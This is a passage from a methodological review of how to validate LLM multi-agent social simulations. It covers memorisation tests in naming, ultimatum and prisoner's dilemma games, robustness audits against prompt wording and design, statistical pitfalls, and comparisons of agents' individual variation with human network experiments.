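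However, all the agents had seen the names in the same order. The follow-up shuffled the lists and replaced unreadable answers with random ones. Seven of eight models still agreed every time, but the shared order had hidden a period of negotiation. The five fast models now needed 75 to 129 interactions, and Gemma-2 went from 130 to 250. Qwen2.5-7B agreed in only two of three runs and took 14 to 24 times as long as before.

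Even with shuffled lists, the fast models and Gemma-2 settled on the same name as before, which suggests that they shared a preference for the name itself. Ashery and colleagues had seen the same effect when the whole alphabet was available. Their populations always chose A because individual agents overwhelmingly preferred it. Their main experiment left A out. It also shuffled the letters from the start, so SILICA's control exposes a flaw in SILICA's first design but not in theirs.

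SILICA's agents, helped by a common preference, agreed much faster than agents in the classic naming game, which uses no language models and takes a median of 2,076 interactions. One model, R1-Distill, took as long with shuffled lists as without them, but moved from A to E. The control changed both the order and the handling of unreadable answers, so it cannot separate their effects.

SILICA also includes a version that rewards agents for choosing different names. Bin Tareaf reports that this reward did not reverse convention formation and counts the result in the finding's favour. The result could equally suggest that the agents were not responding to the payoffs, which should have stopped them from agreeing.

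### Committed minorities and what the dispute has settled

Both studies also tested how easily a few agents can overturn a convention. The program adds a committed minority to a population that has agreed on another name. Whenever a committed agent meets an ordinary one, their names don't match, which gives the ordinary agent a reason to switch.

Ashery and colleagues found tipping points from 2 to 67% of the group (the human range is 21 to 25%), depending on the model and on which name the minority had to displace. The lowest was a single agent in a population of 48 Llama-3-70B agents. Llama-3.1-70B populations abandoned the weaker name without any committed minority.

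In SILICA, two models tipped when the minority reached 20%, and five needed 30% or more. Two others kept their convention against every minority tested, up to 40%. None of the seven measurable tipping points fell inside the human range, although the two at 20% came close, since the difference between 20% and 21% in a group of 24 is less than one agent.

Flint Ashery and colleagues argue that these reversals are evidence against contamination, because an agent following a script for coordination games would keep the established name. The reversals show that agents respond to their recent partners, but not that they do so as people would, and a range of 2 to 67% suggests they don't. The strongest evidence against simple recall is the collective bias and the unprompted switch in Llama-3.1, since the model could not have learned from any published experiment that M should beat Q.

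On this point the evidence favours Ashery and colleagues, because neither the pruning rule nor a remembered result explains what their populations did. Barrie and Törnberg have established more narrowly that agreement by itself is poor evidence of a human-like process, since a model can have learned beforehand that such games end in agreement. That finding matters more to anyone simulating people. Ashery and colleagues did not claim otherwise, and state that they were studying populations of AI agents, not stand-ins for people.

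A larger population does not make the result more human. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), GPT-4o populations chose between the words "White" and "African". Their bias towards "African" rose from 0.63 in the smallest populations to 1.00 in the largest, where every run ended the same way. A researcher might mistake this consistency for reliability when it reflects the amplified preference of one model.

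### An ultimatum game in which rejection pays

Flint Ashery and colleagues concede that recall is a bigger concern for the ultimatum game than for the naming game, because the ultimatum game has a well-known human result that models could copy. When the researchers informally questioned models about it in early 2024, most replied that their choices were based on the literature.

SILICA tests this game by changing one payoff so that a responder who rejects an offer gets 40 points instead of nothing. A responder trying to maximize its points should now reject any offer below 40, whereas one that applies the human threshold of about a third will still reject only offers up to about 30.

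| Offer out of 100 | Wants points, standard game | Wants points, rejection pays 40 | Uses the human threshold in either game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 25, 30 | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| 33, 37 | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| 40 | Accept | Either | Accept |
| 45, 50 | Accept | Accept | Accept |

In the altered game, the two responders differ only on the offers of 33 and 37. Accepting 33 earns 7 points less than rejecting it, and accepting 37 earns 3 less. The test does not assume that people are selfish, because someone who turns down 25 points over an unfair split has even more reason to turn down 33 when rejection earns 40. Nobody has run this version with people, though, so following the payoffs here does not count as a match with human data.

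At first, SILICA's responders saw only the offers their proposers made. Each proposer ran on the same model as its responder, and seven of the nine models never offered between 30 and 40. Bin Tareaf therefore had the program make the offers, presenting each of the nine amounts in the table twenty times in both versions of the game. This produced an acceptance function, which gives the chance that a model accepts each offer. A model's threshold here is roughly the highest offer it still tends to reject.

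| Threshold once rejection pays 40 | Models |
|---|---|
| Sits where the payoffs put it | R1-Distill |
| Moves up | Qwen3-14B (25 to 33), Qwen2.5-7B (33 to 40) |
| Moves down | Qwen2.5-14B (33 to 10), Mistral-7B (50 to 45) |
| Does not move | Qwen3-4B, Qwen1.5-7B, Gemma-2 |
| Appears at 30, where there was none | Qwen3-32B |
| None | Qwen3-8B, Phi-3, Llama-3.1 |

R1-Distill rejected offers from 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted those of 40 and above. It is the only reasoning-trained model in the study, and the Qwen3 models ran without their optional reasoning mode. Working through the payoffs before answering may explain why R1-Distill behaved differently, but results from one model are not enough to establish that. All twelve models were small, so a researcher using a stronger model would need to repeat the test.

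Some of the other classifications are debatable. Bin Tareaf counts Qwen2.5-7B's move as partial, but an agent loses nothing by rejecting an offer of exactly 40, so a threshold of 40 is as profitable as one of 37 if the agent applies it consistently. Mistral's threshold moved in the wrong direction, falling when rejection became more valuable, but this brought it closer to the profitable threshold because Mistral had initially been rejecting too much.

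Bin Tareaf considers Qwen3-32B the clearest case of a memorised threshold, because it rejected 30 and accepted 33 and 37, as research on people would suggest. However, the model showed a threshold only in the altered game, which is odd if it was recalling one, because recall should be easiest in the familiar version.

Other models barely responded to the situation. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, including 10 points when rejecting would have earned 40. Qwen1.5-7B and Gemma-2 rejected nearly every offer in the standard game, where accepting always earns more than rejecting.

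An average rejection rate hides all of this. If proposers always offer 50, a responder that follows payoffs, one with a memorised threshold and one that accepts anything will all have a rejection rate of zero. Counting how many decisions fit the altered payoffs is not much better. SILICA's rule labels a model as following the payoffs if at least 70% of its decisions fit them, and as following the script if 30% or fewer do. Leaving out the offer of 40, where either answer pays the same, the fixed schedule gives these scores:

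| Responder | Decisions that fit the payoffs | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects below 40, accepts above | 8 of 8 (100%) | Follows payoffs |
| Rejects up to 30, accepts the rest | 6 of 8 (75%) | Follows payoffs |
| Rejects everything | 6 of 8 (75%) | Follows payoffs |
| Accepts everything | 2 of 8 (25%) | Follows script |

A responder that applies the memorised human threshold wrongly counts as following payoffs, as does one that rejects everything. A responder that accepts everything counts as following the script, although the human script is to reject low offers. Bin Tareaf acknowledges that rejecting nearly everything can earn a high score, and reports thresholds for that reason. An altered-payoff test should examine the choices for each offer separately, especially for offers where the remembered script and the payoffs lead to different choices.

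### Defection with nothing to gain

The repeated prisoner's dilemma gives a simpler sign of memory. SILICA's altered version makes cooperation pay more in every round, whatever the other player does, which removes the usual reason to defect in the last round. Yet Qwen3-32B, which never defected in the first nine rounds, defected in 32% of final rounds. Three of the ten models tested sometimes defected in this way.

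If the model had generally misunderstood the payoffs, it would have defected in earlier rounds too. The last-round effect persisted after its cause was removed, so the model seems to have learned it from accounts of the usual game. The effect is easy to miss because a 32% defection rate in one round out of ten lowers average cooperation by only about 3 percentage points, and in the standard game it would have looked like realistic human behavior.

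### Inventing a new game

A model cannot recall the result of a game that nobody has described. Teo proposes using such games and having the researcher, before testing, search the main public sources of training text for the game's payoffs and labels and commit to the finding that they are absent. Without that commitment, a researcher who dislikes a human-like result could always blame undiscovered contamination. The search can still miss contamination, because developers do not publish all of their training data and a search for particular numbers or names will not find the same structure under another description.

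Barrie and Törnberg see a larger difficulty. A new game has no human results, so researchers must recruit people to play it, and the game must also reveal something worth knowing about human behaviour. The simulation no longer saves the cost of the experiment it was meant to replace, at least for that game.

An easier compromise is to change the payoffs in a familiar game. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) preregisters predictions for payoff combinations that people had not yet played. This guards against a model reproducing a specific memorized number, though the model may still have learned the general pattern from the literature.

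## Changing the wording and design to see if the result holds

Changing a game's payoffs gives an agent a reason to behave differently, but many details of a prompt should not, such as whether the persona is written as a sentence or a list, which action is mentioned first and how the history is laid out. If the result depends on these details, it may reflect the prompt more than it reflects people. Researchers can check this by changing the details and running the simulation again.

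### Two kinds of change

A representation change alters how the same information is presented to the model, for example by putting BROWN before GREEN in the list of actions. A design change alters what the agents are told or how the simulated system works, for example by giving them a selfish persona or a longer memory, or by putting them in a larger group.

Sensitivity to a design change is often reasonable, since people also behave differently when their goals or surroundings change, and it may be what the researcher wants to study. But a representation change gives an agent no reason to act differently. If cooperation collapses because the persona was moved into a table, no theory of cooperation explains the collapse, and the researcher has no grounds for preferring one layout's result. People respond to presentation too, but a researcher who defends an agent's sensitivity this way needs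 evidence that people respond to the same change in the same way.

Researchers disagree about which changes affect only a game's representation and which affect its design. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, count a moral or risk-based description of the prisoner's dilemma as a representation change, because the payoffs stay the same. Bin Tareaf counts similar descriptions as design changes, because they add a judgement about the actions. Ye and colleagues' prompts support Bin Tareaf's view. The moral version describes defection as exploiting the other person. The risk version calls cooperation "safer", although a cooperator can earn nothing and a defector always earns at least 1. Only the standard version names the prisoner's dilemma, so changing the description may also affect whether the model recognises the game.

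A simple check is to ask whether someone who read only one of the two texts would know everything in the other.

### How to make the comparison

The researcher starts from a baseline and changes one factor at a time. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, for example, tested the action labels separately from the sentence that stated the equilibrium, and found that only the labels mattered. If they had changed both at once, they could not have told which was responsible.

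Running both versions with the same random seeds makes the comparison more precise. A seed fixes the program's random choices, such as who meets whom or who is active in a round. With 30 shared seeds, for example, the researcher can subtract one version's result from the other's for each seed, which cancels out luck that affected both. This helps less when most of the randomness comes from the model's choice of words, which the program's seed may not control.

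The unit of analysis should be the run, which is one complete play of the simulation. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends reducing each run to one number before doing any statistical tests. Counting every decision as a separate observation, called pseudoreplication, makes results look far more certain than they are. For example, thirty ten-round games between two agents contain 600 decisions but only 30 independent runs.

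Agents in one run are not independent because each agent's prompt contains what the others did, so one unusual early move can affect everything that follows. Talking may also change how agents answer questions on unrelated subjects. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) gave copies of one model a personality questionnaire before and after 30 rounds of discussion about a budget. Their answers shifted about 0.18 points more per trait than those of copies that received the same briefings but had no discussion. Copies that wrote at similar length on their own showed about three-quarters of this extra shift, so conversation may not be the main cause.

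Testing many changes will produce some false alarms. SILICA's 182 comparisons would yield about nine at the 5% level even if none of the changes had any effect. To limit false alarms, both Bin Tareaf and Ye and colleagues used Holm's method, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With k tests, the smallest must be below 0.05/k, the next below 0.05/(k − 1), and so on until one fails. Too few runs can make these thresholds impossible to meet. With three runs in each condition, there are only 20 ways to divide the six results into two groups, so an exact two-sided test cannot give a p-value below 2/20, or 0.10.

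An equivalence test can show that a result is stable across different wordings or designs, if its margin is the smallest change in the result that would undermine the conclusion. As in comparisons with human data, finding no significant difference is not enough.

Spreading the runs over several wordings also helps. *Brittlebench* (2026) separates the variation due to wording from the variation between repeated runs, and repeating the same prompt averages out only the latter. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 percentage points between wordings and 15 between runs. Thirty runs of one wording give a standard error of √(10² + 15²/30), or about 10.4 points. Six runs of each of five wordings give √(10²/5 + 15²/30), or about 5.2 points, with the same total number of runs.

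### One persona in three formats

Ye and colleagues applied most of these steps to a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1. They ran each condition 30 times on each of four models. They wrote the persona, a strategic player who wants to maximise its long-term payoff, as a short paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. They also varied the description of the game and the layout of the history.

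The table gives the change in cooperation, in percentage points, when two agents with the same prompt played each other. Figures in brackets were not significant after correction.

| Change | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona from paragraph to bullets | −75.2 | −77.7 | −35.7 | −1.3 |
| Persona from paragraph to table | (−1.2) | −14.3 | −36.0 | −7.7 |
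| Game from standard to moral description | +19.3 | (+0.8) | (−9.0) | +2.2 |
| Game from standard to risk description | (+4.7) | +3.3 | (−7.5) | −6.7 |
| Largest difference between history layouts | 6.2 | (2.7) | (13.8) | (1.0) |

GPT-5.2 agents cooperated in 98.2% of choices with the paragraph and 23.0% with the bullets. They also earned 1.48 points less per round with the bullets, so they did worse at the goal that both versions gave them. The 95% confidence interval for the drop in cooperation is 62.0 to 88.3 percentage points, about 13 either side of the estimate. Treating all 600 decisions in each condition as independent would have shrunk that margin to about 3.5 percentage points.

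DeepSeek's results alone would have misleadingly suggested that the choice between a paragraph and bullets hardly matters. Statistical significance can also be a poor guide to effect size. Changing the history layout moved Gemini's cooperation by up to 13.8 points, more than twice as much as GPT-5.2's. But only the GPT-5.2 difference was significant, because Gemini's results varied more.

The published prompts show that the three personas have only roughly the same content, although Ye and colleagues treat them as differing only in format. In the paragraph, a sentence telling the agent to adjust its strategy to gain an advantage ends with the qualification "while staying competitive". In the list, "Stay strategic and competitive" is a separate instruction, as prominent as maximising the payoff. The table also contains that instruction, but labels it "Style" and labels payoff maximisation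 "Goal".

These differences could matter because an agent that takes being competitive as an aim in itself may try to beat its opponent, which it can do in this game only by defecting. GPT-5.2's results fit this reading, since it defected heavily with the list and hardly at all with the table. Gemini's results fit less well, because the list and the table reduced its cooperation equally.

The 75-point drop therefore combines the effects of a new layout and slight rewording. It still shows that the simulation was fragile, since few researchers would expect such small edits to reverse the result. But it does not show that bullet points caused the drop. A cleaner test would put the paragraph's exact words on separate lines, or run the list's words together as a paragraph.

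Unreadable replies are another possible cause. After one retry, the program recorded them as defection, so a format that produced more of them would have made the agents seem less cooperative. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, found that much of the sensitivity to wording reported in ordinary model benchmarks came from rigid scoring methods. In this game, each reply had to give the action and a short reason in a set structure, so the program could reject a reply even when the agent had made a clear choice. Researchers should report how often replies were unreadable for each version of the persona.

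### How interaction can enlarge or shrink an effect

Ye and colleagues also asked whether the persona's format matters more when agents play each other than when they play a fixed strategy. Their fixed opponents were tit-for-tat, random choice, constant cooperation and constant defection. The calculation has three steps:

- S(fixed) is the size of the change in cooperation against each fixed opponent, ignoring its sign and averaged over the four.
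- S(two agents) is the size of the change when two agents play each other.
- The gap is A = S(two agents) − S(fixed). A positive gap means amplification, and a negative gap means attenuation, or a smaller effect.

For GPT-5.2's change from paragraph to bullets, A = 0.752 − 0.271 = 0.481, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.327 to 0.622. Here are the results for all four models:

| Model | Bullets: fixed | Bullets: two agents | Gap | Table: fixed | Table: two agents | Gap |
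|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.271 | 0.752 | +0.481 | 0.589 | 0.012 | −0.578 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.315 | 0.777 | +0.462 | 0.429 | 0.143 | −0.286 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.070 | 0.357 | +0.287 | 0.074 | 0.360 | +0.286 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.101 | 0.013 | −0.088 | 0.055 | 0.077 | +0.022 |

The main result is that interaction amplified the effect of bullets in three models and reduced it in DeepSeek. In GPT-5.2, however, changing the paragraph to a table shifted cooperation by an average of 59 points against fixed opponents but by only 1 point between two agents. Whether interaction amplifies an effect therefore depends on the format as well as the model, and a format that has little effect in one setting can have a large effect in another.

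Retaliation can amplify the effect of a change in wording. Suppose an agent defects for good once its opponent has defected, and otherwise defects by chance in 1% of rounds. A new persona format raises that chance to 10%. Against an opponent that always cooperates, cooperation falls by 9 points, from 99% to 90%. When two such agents play ten rounds together, each chance defection sets off lasting retaliation, and average cooperation falls by about 46 points, from about 91% to 45%.

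An effect can shrink if agents exploit only opponents that never retaliate. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same project, reports that GPT-5.2 agents with the table persona earned 2.00 points more per round than those with the paragraph persona when the opponent always cooperated. Against this opponent, defection earns 5 points and cooperation earns 3, so the table agents must have defected in practically every round and the paragraph agents in practically none. Yet two table agents playing each other cooperated about 97% of the time. Effects also shrink when agents nearly always cooperate under both versions, or nearly always defect under both.

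The gaps may not be due to interaction alone, because the prompts also differed between the two settings. Agents facing a fixed strategy were told that their opponent followed an undisclosed fixed policy, while agents facing each other were told that their opponent was another model with the same kind of prompt. These descriptions alone might lead an agent to exploit the first kind of opponent and cooperate with the second. Using the same description in both settings would remove this problem.

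The measure also depends on which fixed opponents the researcher includes. For example, if the persona's format made no difference against an opponent that always defects, leaving that opponent out would raise GPT-5.2's S(fixed) for bullets from 0.271 to 0.361 and cut the gap from 0.481 to 0.391.

### The same test in a social network

Ye and colleagues then simulated 100 social media users discussing the regulation of AI. Each had a fixed opinion, from strong opposition to strong support, and a fixed set of neighbours. In each of 15 rounds, the active agents saw recent posts from their neighbours and could post, repost, reply or stay silent. The researchers wanted to know whether agents interacted mainly with others who shared their opinion, a pattern known as an echo chamber.

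One measure was the share of reposts and replies that stayed within an opinion group. Another, stance assortativity, compares that share with the share expected from random mixing:

r = (observed share − expected share) / (1 − expected share)

If 55% of interactions stay within groups and random mixing would give 40%, r is 0.15/0.60, or 0.25.

The agents' personas were written either as bulleted profiles or as prose. The bulleted profiles gave the agent's opinion as a number with a key, such as −2 for strong opposition, while the prose gave it in words. Both versions contain the same information, so this is a fairer test of changing the representation than the one in the prisoner's dilemma, although it changes how the opinion is expressed as well as the layout.

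| Effect of prose instead of bullets | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same type of action chosen | 99.7% | 93.6% | 85.0% | 66.3% |
| Same person targeted | 55.1% | 59.3% | 61.0% | 14.4% |
| Targeting of other opinion groups (points) | +5.15 | −0.93 | +2.31 | −7.35 |
| Stance assortativity | −0.194 | (−0.002) | −0.035 | (−0.023) |
| Share of interactions within groups | −0.051 | +0.010 | −0.023 | +0.072 |

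GPT-5.2 agents nearly always chose the same type of action with either persona, but the persona often changed whom they directed it at. The prose persona made them interact more across opinion groups and weakened the echo chamber. It made DeepSeek agents interact more within their own groups. A researcher who recorded only how often agents posted or replied would have missed the change in GPT-5.2.

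The low agreement on targets is hard to interpret without running the same format twice to see how much agreement to expect. Two runs with identical personas would also differ somewhat, because the models choose words with some randomness and early differences change what agents see later. The measure also counts a decision as a disagreement when neither agent targeted anyone. The differences between groups of runs are better evidence, though Ye and colleagues caution that they have not shown that the change in targets caused the change in the network.

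Some design changes also had effects. Raising each agent's chance of being active from 0.3 to 0.5 increased assortativity by 0.068 to 0.108 in all four models. Extending the memory from two rounds to four increased assortativity in every model except GPT-5.2. Raising the number of visible posts from five to ten had little effect.

Robustness tests need repeating as much as the simulations they examine. Ye and colleagues' earlier paper reached a different conclusion about two of these factors in GPT-5.2. It found that showing more posts strengthened the echo chamber, raising assortativity from 0.247 to 0.277, and that the chance of being active had no significant effect. The later paper estimates the effect of showing more posts at 0.001. The earlier paper did not correct for multiple tests, but that does not explain the difference in effect size, because a correction changes only an estimate's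 significance.

### A wider test on smaller models

Bin Tareaf tested more changes on more models, with fewer runs for each. SILICA includes six representation changes, such as listing the actions in the opposite order or writing the history as a story, and nine design changes, such as a selfish persona or an instruction to reason step by step. Each change alters one factor. In the repeated games, Bin Tareaf generally compared ten runs of each changed version with 30 baseline runs.

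After correction, 8 of 71 representation comparisons (11%) and 56 of 111 design comparisons (50%) were significant. Most of the sensitivity was therefore to content, which is easier to defend than sensitivity to representation. The 11% may be too high, because Bin Tareaf left out comparisons in which every run gave the same result, and those are the most stable cases. It may also be too low, because ten runs can easily miss a small effect.

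Some representation effects were large. Reversing the order of the two actions reduced cooperation by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B and by 40 in Llama-3.1. Phi-3 agents agreed on a name in 90% of baseline runs but in none when the persona was put in a table. Most models reacted less to the layout of SILICA's persona than GPT-5.2 did to the layout of Ye and colleagues' persona, possibly because SILICA's baseline persona was neutral and theirs was strategic.

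Asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step reduced its cooperation by 99 points. Negative results were also fragile. Llama-3.1 agents never formed a naming convention in the baseline setup but always did when given a selfish persona.

Newer models may depend less on the order of the options. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) tested games in which two players have to choose the same option without communicating. Shuffling the options reduced success by an average of 10.5 percentage points, but by only 3 to 6 points in more advanced models such as GPT-5.2.

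Randomising the order of the options is an easy precaution. Affonso did this in every round and used randomly chosen pairs of letters as labels. Randomisation can remove a bias, but it can also hide a problem. A model that always picks the first option would cooperate in about half of its choices, which could be mistaken for moderate human cooperation. Researchers should record the order and compare how often the model cooperates when that option comes first and when it comes second.

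A model can also give stable results without behaving like people. One that cooperates regardless of the prompt will pass every test of wording, even though people do not cooperate so consistently.

### A checklist, and how to shorten it

Ye and colleagues organise the choices a researcher might test into a taxonomy called TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits in LLM Simulations), with five kinds of representation change and eight kinds of design change.

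| Kind | What to vary | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Format | Persona as prose, bullets or a table |
| Representation | Order and place of instructions | Same instruction at the start or end |
| Representation | Wording and labels | Agents called A and B, or Alice and Bob |
| Representation | Presentation of history | Transcript or list |
| Representation | Sequence of interaction | Which agent speaks first |
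| Design | Model | Developer, size, temperature |
| Design | Agent specification | Goals, personality, demographics |
| Design | Internal state and reasoning | Whether and how agents update beliefs |
| Design | Memory | Number of rounds remembered |
| Design | Interaction rules | Who can act, and what they see |
| Design | Intervention | Timing or target of a moderator's warning |
| Design | Environment | Network, or ranking of posts |
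| Design | Population | Number and mix of agents |

The TRAILS taxonomy is useful as a reminder, but researchers still have to check how each change affects the information the agent gets. Its examples of representation changes include showing the last three turns instead of the full history and calling someone a "Democrat" instead of "Left", both of which alter what the agent knows. TRAILS also leaves out how researchers measure and score the results, which they need to check separately.

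Testing even one alternative for each of the 13 items, with 30 runs on each of four models, would take 1,560 runs in addition to the baselines. *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents* (2026), which varied the wording, context and names in an epidemic simulation, warns that the cost of such testing can become prohibitive.

Ye and colleagues suggest varying the factors that bear on the proposed explanation, trying several alternatives for each, and testing more than one family of models. For example, the persona's wording matters more than the layout of the history if the claim is that cooperation comes from agents' strategic goals, but the history becomes central if the claim is that agents punish past betrayals. The number of checks needed depends on how strong the claim is.

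The evidence so far suggests first changing the model, the order and labels of the actions, and the persona's wording, since each has produced very large shifts in results. These checks are best run in the full interactive simulation, because tests against fixed opponents, though simpler, would have misjudged how much GPT-5.2's persona format mattered when two agents interacted.

Changing one factor at a time cannot detect factors that matter only in combination. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) describes a way to vary factors together while testing fewer than all the combinations. Four factors with two settings each have 16 combinations, but a carefully chosen eight are enough to estimate each factor's own effect without mixing it up with the joint effect of any two factors. With 80 runs, this design compares 40 runs with 40 for every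 factor, whereas testing a baseline and four single changes compares only 16 with 16. However, it cannot distinguish some joint effects from each other.

With more factors, a researcher can draw the settings at random for each run. Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues (2026), in *The Silicon Society Cookbook*, did this for seven features of a simulated social network, with 595 runs drawn from 1,024 possible combinations. The choice of model mattered most, while adding a biased news account had no measurable effect. Some effects depended on the model or the number of agents, so testing each factor separately would not have predicted their combined effects.

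Researchers should also list what they did not test. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), a study of messages between players, states that its main experiment always labelled the actions A and B, with A listed first, and never repeated the key conditions with B first. Given how reversing the order affected Qwen3-14B, readers can see that this is the check to run next.

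## Comparing individual differences and decision rules

A simulation's agents can behave unlike any group of people and still match the human average, even when the researcher rewords the prompt. The network experiment that Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues repeated with language models shows how this can happen.

### What people did

The human players were 1,229 final-year pupils, aged 17 and 18, from 42 high schools in Aragón, Spain, according to *Gender Differences in Cooperation*. In *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012) placed 625 of them on the four-neighbour grid and 604 on an uneven network, where each had between 2 and 16 neighbours. The pupils played 51 rounds with fixed neighbours and 59 in which the program reshuffled everyone's neighbours each time.

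The type of network made no difference to cooperation, although many theoretical models predicted that the uneven one would encourage it. With fixed neighbours, cooperation started at around 60% on both networks, dropped quickly to about 40% and then fell slowly to about 30%.

A few pupils cooperated in more than 70% of rounds, a sizeable group in fewer than 20%, and most fell in between. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues concluded that there were at least three types: people who nearly always cooperated, people who nearly always defected, and "moody" conditional cooperators, whose next move depended on their own last move as well as their neighbours'. After cooperating, people were more likely to cooperate again if many neighbours had cooperated. After defecting, they responded only weakly to their neighbours and, if anything, cooperated less when the neighbours had cooperated more.

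To check that people were responding to their neighbours, the researchers moved each person's whole sequence of moves to a random place in the network and recalculated the curves, repeating this a million times. The association with neighbours' moves disappeared. The association with the person's own last move remained, as expected, because each person's moves stayed in the same order. The same check works on simulated agents and needs no further calls to the model.

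### Nine models and one close average

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tried nine models and used Llama 4 for the rest of the study because it came closest to the human average. Its agents reproduced the early decline in cooperation and the later levelling off. They also cooperated about as much on the uneven network as on the grid, which was the main finding with human players. The correlation between the human and simulated averages over the rounds was 0.61 on the grid and 0.62 on the uneven network.

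Since the researchers chose Llama 4 for its average cooperation on the fixed grid, the other conditions are a fairer test. When neighbours were reshuffled, cooperation on the grid was 8 percentage points lower among people and 5 points lower among agents. On the uneven network, it was again 8 points lower among people but 5 points higher among agents. Some of that mismatch may arise because the same pupils played both versions in sequence and could carry over experience, whereas the agents remembered only the last round.

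How the researchers chose the model also limits what they can conclude about individual differences. They found too little variety in Llama 4 and then in Qwen3-32B, but a model with a worse average might have had a spread closer to that of humans. A researcher who needs a varied population should compare the spread of every candidate model before choosing one.

### How much of the spread is chance

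Even identical agents will end up with slightly different cooperation rates, just as identical coins give different numbers of heads. If every agent cooperates with probability p in each of T rounds, independently of what happened before, the standard deviation of their individual rates will be

√(p(1 − p) / T)

For the agents on the fixed grid, chance alone would give a standard deviation of √(0.291 × 0.709 / 51), or 0.064. The actual standard deviation was 0.069, so chance accounts for nearly all of it. For people, chance would give 0.068, but the actual standard deviation was 0.170. Subtracting the chance variance from the total variance and taking the square root gives lasting differences of about 0.16 among people and 0.03 among agents. The calculation is rough because real players' moves are not independent from round to round, but the gap is far too large for that to explain.

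| Condition | People: mean | People: SD | Agents: mean | Agents: SD | Agents: SD expected from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed neighbours | 0.368 | 0.170 | 0.291 | 0.069 | 0.064 |
| Grid, reshuffled | 0.292 | 0.209 | 0.238 | 0.047 | 0.055 |
| Uneven network, fixed | 0.405 | 0.158 | 0.314 | 0.148 | 0.065 |
| Uneven network, reshuffled | 0.322 | 0.209 | 0.361 | 0.089 | 0.063 |

On the reshuffled grid, the agents' totals differed from one another even less than totals from coin flips would. This can happen when agents switch moves slightly more often than chance, because switching pulls each agent's total towards the middle.

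On the uneven network with fixed neighbours, the agents' spread almost equals the human one. The extra variety compared with the grid probably came from the agents' positions in the network, because both groups had the same model and nearly the same prompt. Among people, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found no significant trend in cooperation with the number of neighbours. A researcher could test this explanation by comparing only agents with the same number of neighbours. If the spread shrinks towards the chance level, the variety comes from the agents' circumstances rather than their character.

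### The coin-flipper baseline

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance to compare people's individual cooperation rates with those of agents. As a baseline, they simulated players who cooperated at random, each with a probability equal to the average human cooperation rate.

| Distance from people | Agents only | 80% agents, 20% random players | Coin-flippers |
|---|---|---|---|
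| Grid, fixed neighbours | 0.101 | 0.081 | 0.085 |
| Grid, reshuffled | 0.136 | 0.095 | 0.125 |
| Uneven network, fixed | 0.091 | 0.095 | 0.074 |
| Uneven network, reshuffled | 0.109 | 0.093 | 0.126 |

In three of the four conditions, the coin-flippers matched human behavior more closely than the unmixed agents did. On the fixed grid, they matched it about as closely as the mixed population, which was the best simulation in the main comparison.

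The researchers infer from the grid result that independent behaviour around the average can largely explain people's differences. Their own standard deviations contradict this, since people had a spread of 0.170 and coin-flippers would have only 0.068. The coin-flippers and the best simulation are about equally far from people, and both are much farther away than two random halves of the human group would probably be from each other (about 0.02).

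The comparison is also slightly unfair to the agents, because the researchers gave the coin-flippers the human average while the agents had to arrive at their own. On the grid, the agents' average was 0.077 too low, and the Wasserstein distance cannot be smaller than the gap between the averages. To compare variety alone, a researcher can first shift both distributions to the same average. Reporting the coin-flipper distance is still good practice, because without it readers might mistake a distance of 0.081 for a close match.

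### Decision rules

The study's published figures are enough to work out how much a player's last move affected the next one. On the fixed grid, people repeated their last move in 64% of rounds and changed it in 36%. About half of the changes, or 18% of rounds, must have been from cooperation to defection, since a player who defects has to return to cooperation before making that change again. People cooperated in 36.8% of rounds, so after cooperating they defected about 18 / 36.8, or 49%, of the time and cooperated again the other 51%. The agents repeated their last move in 58% of rounds, and the same calculation gives their rates.

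| | Cooperated after cooperating | Cooperated after defecting |
|---|---|---|
| People | 51% | 28% |
| Agents | 28% | 30% |

A person's last move was a useful guide to the next one, but an agent's told an observer almost nothing.

Lasting differences between people create part of this pattern. Players who have just cooperated include more habitual cooperators, who would have cooperated anyway. If each person had cooperated at random with their own fixed probability, a spread of 0.16 in those probabilities would have produced cooperation rates of about 43% after cooperating and 33% after defecting, a little under half of the observed gap. A researcher who pools everyone's moves can therefore mistake a mixture of types of player for a decision rule, and should also compare each person's moves with that person's own average.

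The mismatch is larger when the comparison takes neighbours into account. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues calculated the chance of cooperating at each level of cooperation among the neighbours. The agents' chance differed from the humans' by an average of 39 percentage points after a cooperative move and 22 points after a defection. Twenty repeat runs gave consistent results, so one unusual simulation does not explain the difference.

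After a defection, the agents' responses to particular situations are typically 22 points off, but the errors largely cancel out, so their overall rate of 30% is almost exactly right. The researchers describe the agents' slope after a defection as inverted, but people's own slope was weak there, so the inversion matters less than the agents' large error after cooperation.

These rules affect what a simulation predicts about an intervention. If a researcher persuaded some players to cooperate for one round, some human players would probably cooperate again in the next round because they had just done so. The agents would immediately return to their usual rate of cooperation, so the simulation would underestimate how long the effect lasts.

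### What random players repaired

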